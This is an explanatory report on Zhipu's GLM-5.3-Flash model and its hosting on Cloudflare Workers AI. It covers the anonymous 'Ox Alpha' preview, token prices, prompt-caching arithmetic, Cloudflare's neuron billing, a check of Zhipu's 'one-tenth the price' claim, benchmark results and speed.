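# GLM-5.3-Flash: its price and its hosting on Cloudflare Workers AI

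## How GLM-5.3-Flash reached users in August 2026

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that trades abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu released it on 26 August 2026 and put its files online, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Within days Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, was selling access to it. Cloudflare charged the same as Zhipu's list price, which was $0.15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input, $0.50 per million of output and $0.03 per million of cached input.

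### The developer and the host

Zhipu is a Beijing company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Its GLM-5 series began on 12 February 2026 with GLM-5, a model for complex software engineering and for agent work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step jobs using tools such as a code editor. *New Released* (2026), Zhipu's own list of launches, dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April, GLM-5.2 to 16 June and GLM-5.3 to 18 August. In the Chinese business press, LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* dates the last two a few days earlier, to 13 June and 14 August. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with further training, and both use the same base of 743 billion parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash has a different architecture and is less than half the size. It is the first model in the series built from the start to take in images and video as well as text.

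Cloudflare, a San Francisco company best known for speeding up and protecting websites, rents out AI models through a service called Workers AI. A customer's program sends a request, Cloudflare runs the model on its own hardware, and the customer pays for the tokens. This is called "serverless" because the customer has no server to rent or look after. Chen, Flansburg and colleagues explain in *Powering the agents*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that customers avoid paying for whole graphics processors (GPUs) but compete with everyone else's traffic for capacity, with no strict guarantee that a given request will go through.

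For most of its life Workers AI concentrated on small models. Chen and colleagues give as one reason that open models had long trailed far behind those of the leading labs. They date the change to Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which Workers AI began to offer on 19 March 2026. Cloudflare's engineers had already been using it themselves. One of their agents, which checks the company's code for security holes, processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. By what the post calls "rough math", that would have cost $2.4 million a year on a mid-tier proprietary model, and moving to Kimi cut the cost by 77%. (This is a seller's estimate, in a post that advertises the product.)

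The break was a little less sharp than the post suggests. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) for Workers AI shows that the catalogue gained OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model in August 2025, and one of the same size from Nvidia eight days before Kimi K2.5. But the catalogue did change quickly after March. Cloudflare added Kimi K2.6 in April and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 12 June. In May it announced the retirement of a batch of older models, most of them small. The batch included Kimi K2.5, only seven weeks after its debut, and Cloudflare planned to redirect its requests to K2.6, which costs more. GLM-5.2 arrived on 16 June, so by August Cloudflare had some experience with Zhipu's large models.

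### Tokens, weights and APIs

Language models process text as tokens, and a thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. Hosts charge per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Input is everything the user's program sends, including instructions, attached files and the question, and output is everything the model writes back.

Input adds up quickly because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the program resends the whole conversation with every new message, even though usually only the last few lines are new. The host can store its work on the earlier part instead of repeating it. It bills these already processed tokens, called cached input tokens, at a lower rate.

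A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, while developers of open-weight models publish theirs for download. Other companies, called hosts, can then run these models on their own machines and sell access to them. Customers' programs send requests to a model and receive replies through an interface called an API. The API is first-party when the model's developer sells the access. Zhipu provides the first-party API for GLM-5.3-Flash, and Cloudflare is an outside host.

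### A free week as "Ox Alpha"

GLM-5.3-Flash first reached users on 20 August under the name Ox Alpha. It was free on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to a host running the chosen model, and on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. According to OpenRouter's original listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), the provider had chosen to stay anonymous during the preview and would retain users' prompts and the model's replies but not train on them.

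OpenCode promised a free week with a "near-unlimited" quota and announced that the provider had prepared capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). OpenRouter offered a shorter free period, telling users by email that free access on its route would run through Monday 24 August, according to OODA Loop's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*. Early results helped attract users. Ben Davis, a developer, ran the model on ten tasks from the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE. It scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks, though Davis warned that such a small sample proves little.

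People speculated about who had built Ox Alpha. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter Data Points, collected the clues. Zhipu was an early favourite, because Ox Alpha's replies were nearly identical to those of Zhipu's models and it seemed to split text into tokens the same way. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was also a candidate. Then testers concluded that the model used an OpenAI tokenizer, and speculation moved to Microsoft. The developer was in fact Zhipu, which had similarly tested GLM-5 on OpenRouter in February under the name Pony Alpha.

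How much traffic the test drew depends on who was counting, and where:

| Reported by | Tokens | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai Global | about 23.2 trillion | OpenRouter only, seven-day window as of 25 August |
| LatePost | over 50 trillion | OpenRouter and other outside platforms, five days |
| Caixin, via china.org.cn | over 60 trillion | OpenRouter and OpenCode together |

The figures need not conflict. If the first two cover roughly the same days, less than half of the traffic went through OpenRouter, and OpenCode presumably carried most of the rest. The last figure, which *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) takes from the financial outlet Caixin, may cover a longer stretch of the test. On OpenRouter alone, Ox Alpha handled twice as many tokens as the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Fifty trillion tokens in five days is 10 trillion a day,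 a tenth of the capacity that OpenCode had advertised.

Yicai Global points out that token counts do not show the number of users, the share of tasks that succeeded or the income. The same china.org.cn article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who described the traffic as real paid use by developers who did not know the provider. The test was in fact free, with almost no limit on use, so a coding agent left running could get through a great many tokens that nobody would have bought.

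### The release and the half-price fortnight

Late on 26 August, Beijing time, Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and that Chinese-made chips had handled all the test traffic. OpenRouter updated its listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), to name Zhipu as the provider that retained the prompts. Zhipu released the weights under the permissive MIT licence on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the announcement and the release the next morning.

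The model has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for any one token. It accepts text, images and video and replies in text. Its context window, the most it can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens (usually rounded to a million), and a single reply can be up to 131,072 tokens long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

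Zhipu advertised the model at one-tenth of the price of GLM-5.2 and halved that price for the first two weeks. The discount was due to end at 16:00 UTC on 9 September (midnight in Beijing), according to a notice on OpenRouter's page for a free, rate-limited version of the model (*Z.ai*, 2026). At least one outside host also offered a discount. Telnyx (2026) added the model on 27 August, running it on its own GPUs, with an introductory discount of 50% through 9 September. Anyone who first tried GLM-5.3-Flash in August therefore probably paid nothing or half price, so a bill from those weeks is a poor guide to the list price.

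### When Cloudflare listed the model

Cloudflare seems to have added GLM-5.3-Flash to Workers AI on the day Zhipu unveiled it. Cloudflare's *Changelog* lists updates to all the company's products from newest to oldest, and the model's entry sits between two firewall updates dated 25 and 26 August. Zhipu had not yet unveiled the model on the 25th, so the 26th is by far the most likely date. A copy of Cloudflare's documentation stored on 31 August also includes the model, so it was listed by then at the latest. Same-day hosting would also fit Cloudflare's record, since it added GLM-5.2 on the release date given in Zhipu's own list.

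Zhipu launched the larger GLM-5.3 before Flash but held back its weights over cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. An outside host needs a model's weights before it can start serving it, and Flash's weights came out on release day. In Cloudflare's changelog, the entry for GLM-5.3 comes after the one for Flash.

Cloudflare offers close to the full model. *glm-5.3-flash*, the model's page in Cloudflare's documentation, marks it as "Cloudflare-hosted" and lists the whole 1,048,576-token context window. GLM-5.2 had started with only a quarter of its window, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026). The page for Flash also lists vision among the features, and the changelog describes it as the first GLM model on Workers AI to accept input other than text. The page has no separate entry for video,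 so customers who need video input should test it first. The listed prices include no launch discount. The free tier does not cover the model, so customers need either Cloudflare's Workers Paid plan or prepaid credits.

### Ways to get the model

Zhipu's API is the most direct route, and it bills by the token. Zhipu also sells the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers with a usage quota. At launch, the company gave out 10,000 trial passes for the plan each day, according to 杨 (2026), *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Zhipu also offers the model through a chat site, the coding tool ZCode and an agent called AutoClaw, according to its launch post, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*.

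The weights are free to download, and Hugging Face's *Is this Ox Alpha?*, a page of users' comments and setup instructions, includes commands for starting a private server. The model uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time, but all of them have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Most people will therefore need a host to run the model, and because the weights are open, they can choose which one.

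The choice of providers grew quickly, and by early November OpenRouter's main page for the model, *Z.ai* (2026), listed 36, including Zhipu itself but not Cloudflare. Cloudflare's customers reach the model through their Cloudflare accounts, either from programs already running on its network or through an interface that uses the same format as OpenAI's, so software written for OpenAI's models needs little change.

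Zhipu has since added two variants. FlashX is a faster version of the same model and was on sale by mid-September at a higher price. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 FlashX* (2026) lists speeds of up to 200 tokens per second. FlashX-Legal has further training for legal research, contract review and drafting. Cloudflare's August listing is for the standard GLM-5.3-Flash.

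## What Cloudflare charges and how a bill adds up

For GLM-5.3-Flash, Cloudflare charges $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.03 per million of cached input and $0.50 per million of output. A long coding session can cost almost four times as much when caching fails as when it works.

These prices may no longer apply on Cloudflare. On 5 November 2026 the company announced that GLM-5.3-Flash would stop responding on 20 November, according to *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, which republishes software companies' notices. Cloudflare had first set the date at 15 November. It said it wanted to make room in the catalogue for newer models, and it recommended GLM-5.3 and a newer DeepSeek model to customers who need a frontier model. By 20 November, GLM-5.3-Flash would have been on Workers AI for less than three months. Zhipu and other hosts bill in the same three parts,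 so the same arithmetic works with their rates.

### Why there are three prices

A model first processes the input, a stage called prefill, and then writes the output. During prefill the hardware can work on many tokens at once, but each output token normally needs its own pass through the model. This is the main reason output costs more, here 3.3 times as much as fresh input.

The cached rate is a fifth of the input rate and applies to text for which Cloudflare can skip prefill. Cloudflare still has some costs for this text, because it has to keep the stored work in memory and the model uses that work while writing each new token. The discount was also a business decision. Chen and colleagues explain that Workers AI had always cached input, but began showing customers the number of cached tokens and charging less for them only in March 2026. Cloudflare's *Pricing*, as updated on 24 August,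 still has a cached rate for only six language models, all of them large and from Chinese developers.

There is no separate price for images. Cloudflare presumably converts them into input tokens, as Cloudflare does for Clef, its own family of models.

### Thinking counts as output

GLM-5.3-Flash is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Hosts bill this reasoning as output. Users cannot turn it off, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash Pricing* by Qubrid AI, another host, which recommends the reasoning effort setting as the main way to control costs. Doubleword, also a host, lists six effort levels for the model, from "minimal" to "max", with no "off" option. Some other models do let users turn reasoning off, including Inkling 2 Small, which Cloudflare added in November, according to Releasebot.

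A short answer can therefore cost more than its length suggests. If the model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 100-token answer, the customer pays for 2,100 output tokens, or about a tenth of a cent.

Cloudflare lists three levels of effort for GLM-5.3-Flash: low, medium and high. It uses the same generic list for GLM-5.3, so the setting may not affect Flash; comparing token counts at each level would show whether it does. Customers can also cap the length of a reply. If the cap is too low, the model may reach it before finishing its reasoning, and the customer then pays for the reasoning without getting an answer.

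### How to get the cached rate

Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes this method, which is called prefix caching. Workers AI reuses its stored work only when a later request matches an earlier one exactly from the first token. If one token changes, everything after it counts as fresh input.

The order of the prompt therefore affects the bill. Cloudflare advises developers to put fixed material first, such as the instructions and the agent's tool descriptions, and anything that changes at the end. A timestamp at the top of the instructions, for example, changes with every request, so nothing after it can come from the cache. Moving the timestamp into the user's message solves the problem.

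The request also has to reach the right copy of the model. Cloudflare runs several copies, and the stored results stay with the one that handled the earlier request. If the next request goes to a different copy, the customer pays the full input rate for the whole prompt. To prevent this, a program can add a header (a labelled line sent with the request) called x-session-affinity, which contains an identifier for the session or agent. Cloudflare then routes requests with the same identifier to the same copy. OpenCode and some other coding tools send the header automatically, according to Chen and colleagues, but developers who write their own software may have to add it themselves.

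The header makes a cache hit more likely but does not guarantee one. The first request in a session usually gets no discount, and Workers AI does not cache very short inputs. Cloudflare promises no minimum storage time, so when an agent resumes after a long break, the customer may have to pay the full rate again for its whole history. Each response includes the number of cached tokens, so customers can check the discount.

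The average price of a million GLM-5.3-Flash input tokens is $0.15 minus $0.12 times the fraction that is cached. It is $0.09 when half of the input is cached and less than $0.04 when 95% is.

### A coding job with 40 calls

Suppose a coding agent calls the model 40 times while fixing a bug. The first prompt contains 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. The prompt then grows by 4,000 tokens with each call, as the agent adds the model's last reply and any files or test results it has read. The model writes 1,000 tokens per call, including its thinking.

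The last prompt is 166,000 tokens long, and all 40 prompts together come to 3.52 million tokens. Only 166,000 of those tokens are new. The other 3.354 million, about 95%, are repeats that can come from the cache.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 166,000 | $0.15 | $0.025 |
| Cached input | 3,354,000 | $0.03 | $0.101 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.50 | $0.020 |
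| Total | 3,560,000 | | $0.146 |

Without caching, the same job costs $0.55. If only half of the possible cache hits occur, perhaps because the program does not send the session header, the job costs $0.35.

Even with caching, more than two thirds of the cost is for text the model has already processed. An 80-call session that grows at the same rate costs $0.48, more than three times as much as the 40-call one, because its later calls include so much history. Two separate 40-call sessions cost $0.29, so starting a new session saves money if the agent can manage without the earlier history.

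More thinking also raises the bill. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per call and the agent leaves the extra thinking out of later prompts, the output costs $0.10 and the whole job costs $0.23.

Hosts often advertise a blended price, which is the average price per million tokens for a particular mix of cached input, fresh input and output. At Cloudflare's rates, it is about $0.04 for the 40-call coding job and $0.10 for the mix Qubrid AI uses, which is seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output. Most of the difference comes from output, which is a tenth of Qubrid's mix but only about 1% of the coding job's tokens. Cloudflare's security agent uses 7 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $290 with the coding job's mix and $710 with Qubrid's.

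### Neurons, free use and paid plans

Cloudflare publishes its prices in dollars per million tokens but bills in neurons, a unit that covers text, images and audio. A thousand neurons cost $0.011. At that rate, a million tokens of GLM-5.3-Flash come to about 13,636 neurons for fresh input, 2,727 for cached input and 45,455 for output. The August table in Cloudflare's *Pricing* predates the model by two days and doesn't list it, but other rows confirm the conversion. For instance, input for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super costs $0.50 per million tokens, or 45,455 neurons.

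The number of neurons Cloudflare charges for a request follows the dollar price, although Cloudflare describes neurons as a measure of the GPU computation the request needs. A million input tokens count as 25,608 neurons on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta. That is nearly twice the figure for GLM-5.3-Flash, yet on the "fast" version of the same Llama model they count as only 4,119. Cloudflare announced "No more neurons" in September 2024, when it began moving to prices per token, but it still uses the unit internally.

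Every account gets 10,000 free neurons a day, worth 11 cents, and the allowance resets at midnight UTC. At GLM-5.3-Flash's rates, it covers about 733,000 tokens of fresh input or 220,000 of output, but customers on the free plan cannot use it on this model. Cloudflare restricted several of its most demanding models to paying customers to free up capacity, and requests to them from free accounts now return an error. *Cloudflare Workers AI*, a set of online notes about the service, dates the rule to 28 July 2026, about a month before GLM-5.3-Flash arrived.

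One of the two ways to pay is the Workers Paid plan, which starts at $5 a month and still includes the free daily neurons. The 40-call job uses about 13,200 neurons. If it is the only job that day, the free allowance covers three quarters of it and the customer pays less than 4 cents for the rest.

The other way is to buy credits in advance through AI Gateway, a Cloudflare service that routes and logs requests to many companies' models. Cloudflare has accepted these credits for Workers AI since 7 August, according to *Cloudflare Workers AI*. They require no monthly plan. Cloudflare deducts the cost of each request from the balance, apparently with no free allowance.

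Credits should be slightly cheaper for someone who only wants the model, leaving aside any fee or tax on buying them. The free daily neurons are worth at most $3.30 over a 30-day month, less than the $5 subscription. The plan makes more sense for people who already need it to run other software on Cloudflare.

An account that pays with credits can also send 50 requests per minute to each of Cloudflare's frontier models, compared with 20 under standard billing. A single agent that waits for each reply is unlikely to reach 20, but a team sharing one account easily could. Requests that are not urgent can go into a queue, which Cloudflare processes when it has spare capacity. Chen and colleagues report that queued requests usually ran within five minutes in the company's internal tests.

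### Other models in the catalogue

The table compares prices per million tokens on Workers AI. The GLM-5.3 prices come from Cloudflare's page for that model, and prices for the other comparison models come from the August price table. The last column comes from the November notice that Releasebot reproduces.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cloudflare's plan for 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
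| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | withdraw |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | withdraw |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | keep, as a recommended replacement |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 | withdraw |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $0.95 | $0.19 | $4.00 | withdraw |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.35 | none listed | $0.75 | keep |

GLM-5.3-Flash is the cheapest of the six for fresh input and for output. Customers who follow Cloudflare's advice and move to GLM-5.3 will pay about nine times as much for the same number of tokens. The 40-call job would cost them $1.28, the same as on GLM-5.2.

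Some smaller models in the catalogue have lower list prices. Google's Gemma 4 26B costs $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output, but the August table gives it no cached rate, so GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper on input once about 42% of the input is cached. The 40-call job would cost $0.36 on Gemma, more than twice as much as on GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has no cached rate either, and with 95% of the input cached, its input price is about ten times GLM-5.3-Flash's average.

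DeepSeek V4 Flash is a closer competitor because its cached input costs less than half as much. Its fresh input costs nearly three times as much, though, so it needs a very high share of cached input to come out ahead. If *c* is the cached share, the average prices per million input tokens are:

- GLM-5.3-Flash: $0.15 − $0.12*c*
- DeepSeek V4 Flash: $0.44 − $0.426*c*

The two input costs are equal when *c* is 0.29 ÷ 0.306, or about 95%. Above that, DeepSeek's input is cheaper. The 40-call job is just above 95%, so DeepSeek's input would cost half a cent less. But its output would cost about three cents more, so the whole job would cost $0.17, compared with $0.15 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

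With that job's ratio of output to input, DeepSeek is cheaper only when at least about 98% of the input is cached. If a job's output tokens exceed about 2% of its input tokens, DeepSeek costs more even with all of the input cached. These comparisons assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely in practice. DeepSeek V4 Flash would match GLM-5.3-Flash's bill for the 40-call job if it used 16% fewer tokens of each kind.

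## Does it cost one-tenth of GLM-5.2?

GLM-5.3-Flash costs almost that little per token, with list prices in dollars about one-ninth of GLM-5.2's. The saving on a whole task is smaller. In mid-2026 figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that host them, GLM-5.2 cost between three and a half and five times as much per task as GLM-5.3-Flash.

### What Zhipu claimed

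Zhipu claimed in its Chinese launch text, as published by DoNews, that Flash was better than GLM-5.2 in benchmarks and real use at only a tenth of the price. The English description also uses the phrase "at one-tenth the price", which Cloudflare copied onto its own page for the model.

Some reports turned this price comparison into a claim about running costs. According to SiliconANGLE, Zhipu said that the model "costs 10 times less to run" than its predecessor. DoNews also confused price with cost in Zhipu's other comparison, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its article gives Flash's price as one-fortieth of Opus's, but the summary DoNews wrote for search engines uses the word "cost" instead.

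"Cost" could mean several things here. The price per token is what the host charges. The cost per task also depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish the task. The serving cost is what the host spends on hardware, power and staff, and a host can cut its prices without spending any less.

Zhipu has not published a serving cost in money for either model, so nobody outside the company can check whether Flash costs one-tenth as much to serve as GLM-5.2. Flash probably costs less, since it uses 18 billion parameters per token and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion. Zhipu also reports that its Chinese chips now match mainstream Nvidia GPUs on cost per token, but that compares two kinds of hardware, not the two models.

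### Price per token

GLM-5.2's prices on Zhipu's own API come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The last two columns show the effect of the launch discount.

| Per million tokens | GLM-5.2 | Flash | Times cheaper | Flash at half price | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.40 | $0.15 | 9.3 | $0.075 | 18.7 |
| Cached input | $0.26 | $0.03 | 8.7 | $0.015 | 17.3 |
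| Output | $4.40 | $0.50 | 8.8 | $0.25 | 17.6 |

An exact tenth of GLM-5.2's prices would be $0.14, $0.026 and $0.44, so Zhipu seems to have rounded up. None of the three price ratios reaches ten, so no mix of tokens can make Flash ten times cheaper. The 40-call coding job from the previous section costs $1.28 at GLM-5.2's prices and $0.15 at Flash's, a ratio of 8.8 when calculated from the unrounded costs.

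LatePost reported that GLM-5.3-Flash costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.8 yuan per million output tokens in China, exactly one-tenth of Zhipu's prices for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 have the same dollar prices. Cached input costs 0.23 yuan, which is 29% of the fresh input price, compared with 20% in dollars, so customers who pay in yuan get a smaller discount for repeated text.

During the half-price launch offer, Zhipu advertised Flash at one-twentieth of GLM-5.3's price. That was again exact in yuan, but in dollars Flash cost slightly more than that. The 40-call job cost 7 cents at the discounted rates.

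Subscribers to Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan get only three times as much use of Flash as of GLM-5.3, not ten times.

### One-fortieth of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists the model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with a discount of up to 90% that lowers cached input to as little as $0.50. At list price, Opus 4.8 costs 33 times as much as Flash for fresh input, 50 times as much for output and, with the full discount, 17 times as much for cached input.

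Because these ratios differ so much, how much more Opus costs than Flash depends on the job. The 40-call job would cost about $3.51 on Opus, before any charge for storing the cached text, or 24 times as much as on Flash. For a job with more output and less repetition, the ratio is closer to 40. Artificial Analysis calculates its blended price from the same mix of tokens as Qubrid AI. With that mix, Opus costs $3.85 per million tokens and Flash $0.10, a ratio of 38.

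That close match with Zhipu's claim is probably a coincidence. The launch text gives the one-fortieth figure, alongside the one-twentieth, as a price during the discount, but at half price the blend is about 76 times cheaper. Cost per task fits the claim better. Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 per task in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and Zhipu advertised Flash at $0.045 per task with the discount, which is exactly one-fortieth as much. At list price, Flash cost $0.09 per task, or one-twentieth as much.

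If the figure came from there, Zhipu compared the model with GLM-5.3 on price per token and with Opus on cost per task, in the same sentence.

### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index and combines the results into a single score. In June, it began publishing a cost per task alongside the score with version 4.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). To calculate that cost, it multiplies the tokens a model uses by their prices, weights each benchmark as it does in the score, and divides by the number of tasks. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that the prices are either the developer's own or the median across hosts.

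The cost covers every task the model attempts, including those it fails. It also depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the calculation uses live measurements of each model's usual cache hit rate, not the rate from the original test run. The figures for Flash here all use its highest reasoning effort, so lower settings should cost less.

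The table gives each model's score and its cost per task. Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times since June, so costs from different rows are not strictly comparable.

| Version of the index | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, June | 51, $0.46 | | | 56, $1.78 |
| 4.1, July | 51, $0.32 | | | 56, $1.80 |
| 4.1.1, August | | 60, $0.68 | 57, $0.09 | |
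| 4.3, autumn | | | 42, $0.25 | 42, $4.08 |
| 5, November and December | | 32, $5.01 | 28, $0.58 | |

The August costs come from Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026), which reproduces Artificial Analysis's results. Comparing them with the June and July rows is reasonable because version 4.1.1 was a minor update. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it mainly replaced the AI models that grade answers, and most scores moved by less than a point.

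Flash was 5.1 times cheaper per task than GLM-5.2 based on the June figure for GLM-5.2, and 3.6 times cheaper based on the July figure. GLM-5.2's score did not change between June and July, and a better cache hit rate could explain its lower cost. In June, GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 output tokens per task, which cost $0.19, so most of its $0.46 cost per task was for input.

Flash's saving per task was smaller than its saving per token because it used more tokens or because fewer of them were cached. Its prices were about nine times lower than GLM-5.2's, but its cost per task was only five times lower. At equal prices, its tokens for each task would therefore have cost about 1.75 times as much as GLM-5.2's, or 2.5 times as much using the July figure.

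The discount briefly made "one-tenth" true per task as well, at least against the June figure, since $0.46 is 10.2 times $0.045.

These costs do not account for how often each model succeeds. Zhipu reports that Flash solved 63.4% of the tasks on DeepSWE and GLM-5.2 solved 46.2%. If an attempt with Flash costs a fifth as much as one with GLM-5.2, a solved task costs about a seventh as much, because fewer attempts fail. Nobody seems to have published the cost ratio on DeepSWE, so this estimate assumes it is the same as on the index.

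### Where the money goes on long tasks

By 1 December, Flash's cost per task had risen to $0.58, more than six times the August figure. Its list price had not changed, but the tasks had become longer.

Artificial Analysis recorded 9.74 billion input tokens and 124 million output tokens for the whole test, or 79 input tokens for every output token. In one benchmark, an office project simulation called AA-Briefcase, the agent can take up to 500 turns on a task. In the 40-call coding job, where most of the input is also repeated history, the ratio is 88 to one.

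At Flash's list prices, the bill for all those tokens depends mostly on the cache:

| Share of input from the cache | Input | Output | Total | Output as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,461 | $62 | $1,523 | 4% |
| Half | $877 | $62 | $939 | 7% |
| 90% | $409 | $62 | $471 | 13% |
| All | $292 | $62 | $354 | 18% |

Even with perfect caching, total spending on input is almost five times that on output, although each output token costs 17 times as much as a cached input token. Without caching, the total cost is more than four times as high. For this kind of work, a host's cached rate and the reliability of its cache matter more than its output price.

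(Dividing these totals by the number of tasks does not give $0.58, because of the weights. The 91 AA-Briefcase tasks count as much towards the index as 3,000 factual questions, and they use far more tokens each.)

Thinking can also raise the input cost. Zhipu recommends keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, and the customer then pays for it again with every later call, usually at the cached rate. In the version of the 40-call job where the model writes 5,000 tokens per call, this raises the total cost from $0.23 to about $0.34.

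Artificial Analysis has no version 5 score or cost per task for GLM-5.2, so the original claim cannot be tested on the newer index. GLM-5.3, which has the same token prices as GLM-5.2, can be compared instead. It costs $5.01 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*, or 8.6 times as much as Flash. That ratio is close to the ratio of their token prices, and the two models produced similar totals of output tokens, 135 million for GLM-5.3 and 124 million for Flash. In August, GLM-5.3 cost 7.6 times as much per task as Flash.

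The saving compared with Opus has shrunk. By late October, Opus 4.8 cost $4.08 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*. That figure is probably from version 4.3, where Flash cost $0.25. Both models scored 42, and Opus cost about 16 times as much.

### Is it better than GLM-5.2?

The price comparison matters little unless Flash works about as well as GLM-5.2, and the evidence that it works better is fairly strong. In addition to the DeepSWE result, Zhipu reports that Flash scored 48.8 on AutomationBench, compared with 26.2 for GLM-5.2. AutomationBench tests whether a model can carry out office workflows across several business apps.

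Zhipu ran those two tests itself. Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA v2, in which AI judges compare the documents and other files that models produce for realistic work assignments. Flash was rated 1773 and GLM-5.2 was rated 1504. On the usual scale for such ratings, Flash would win about four out of five comparisons with GLM-5.2.

Flash also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, 7 points more than GLM-5.2. That puts GLM-5.2 at 53, compared with 57 for Flash on the same version of the index.

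The claim that Flash approaches Opus 4.8 is less certain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, Flash scored 84.3 and Opus 85.0. But Zhipu ran Flash inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a different agent could give a different score. On Zhipu's own coding benchmark, Flash scored 29.0 and Opus 29.5, but Qubrid AI points out that outsiders cannot reproduce that test. The Intelligence Index provides some independent support for the claim. The two models were about level on it in August and had the same score on what was probably version 4.3.

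Flash can score much lower on particular jobs than it does on average. On ExtractBench, which tests how well a model extracts structured data from files, it scored 96.3 on short documents and 51.6 on medium-length ones. It might work very well for invoices, but users processing long contracts would have to split them up or pay to check the results.

### Why 57 became 28

Flash's score on the Intelligence Index fell from 57 in August to 28 in December because Artificial Analysis replaced most of the test.

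The index had become too easy for the best models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test on which these models had reached the ceiling, and added AA-Briefcase and a set of questions about long professional documents. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, to 40%, so that developers would have less chance to train for them. Version 4.3 then added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a private set of AutomationBench tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. Flash's score fell to 42 with version 4.3 and to 28 with version 5.

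The effect can be large. GLM-5.2 scores 77.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*. Other models' index scores also fell. GLM-5.3's went from 60 to 32.

The harder tests separate Flash from the larger GLM-5.3 a little more. Flash was 3 points behind in August, or 5% of GLM-5.3's score, and 4 points behind in December, or about 12%. Flash's lead over the median open model of similar size shrank from 28 points to 5, though newer models have joined that group since August and scores are generally lower.

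### The cost of waiting

Flash is slow, taking 42.7 minutes per task on the December index, compared with 26.5 for GLM-5.3 and a median of 13.8 for comparable models. The 42.7 minutes include only the time the model spends generating text, so running a test suite or waiting for a website would add to the total.

The main problem is the amount Flash writes. It produced 52 tokens per second in December, and 42.7 minutes per task at that speed is about 133,000 tokens. Those tokens cost less than 7 cents at list price, so a task can be slow even when it costs little. Flash's speed was also below average at launch. Eden AI, which sells access to many companies' models, cited a measurement of about 50 tokens per second in August, when the median was about 67, and concluded that "Flash" described the model's price better than its speed.

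Users also wait a long time for the first word of an answer, 89 seconds in December, because the model reasons before answering. Both times were slightly shorter on 5 November, at 84 seconds for the first word and 37.8 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash*. The cost per task was the same on both dates. All these times are for Zhipu's own API, and other hosts may be faster or slower.

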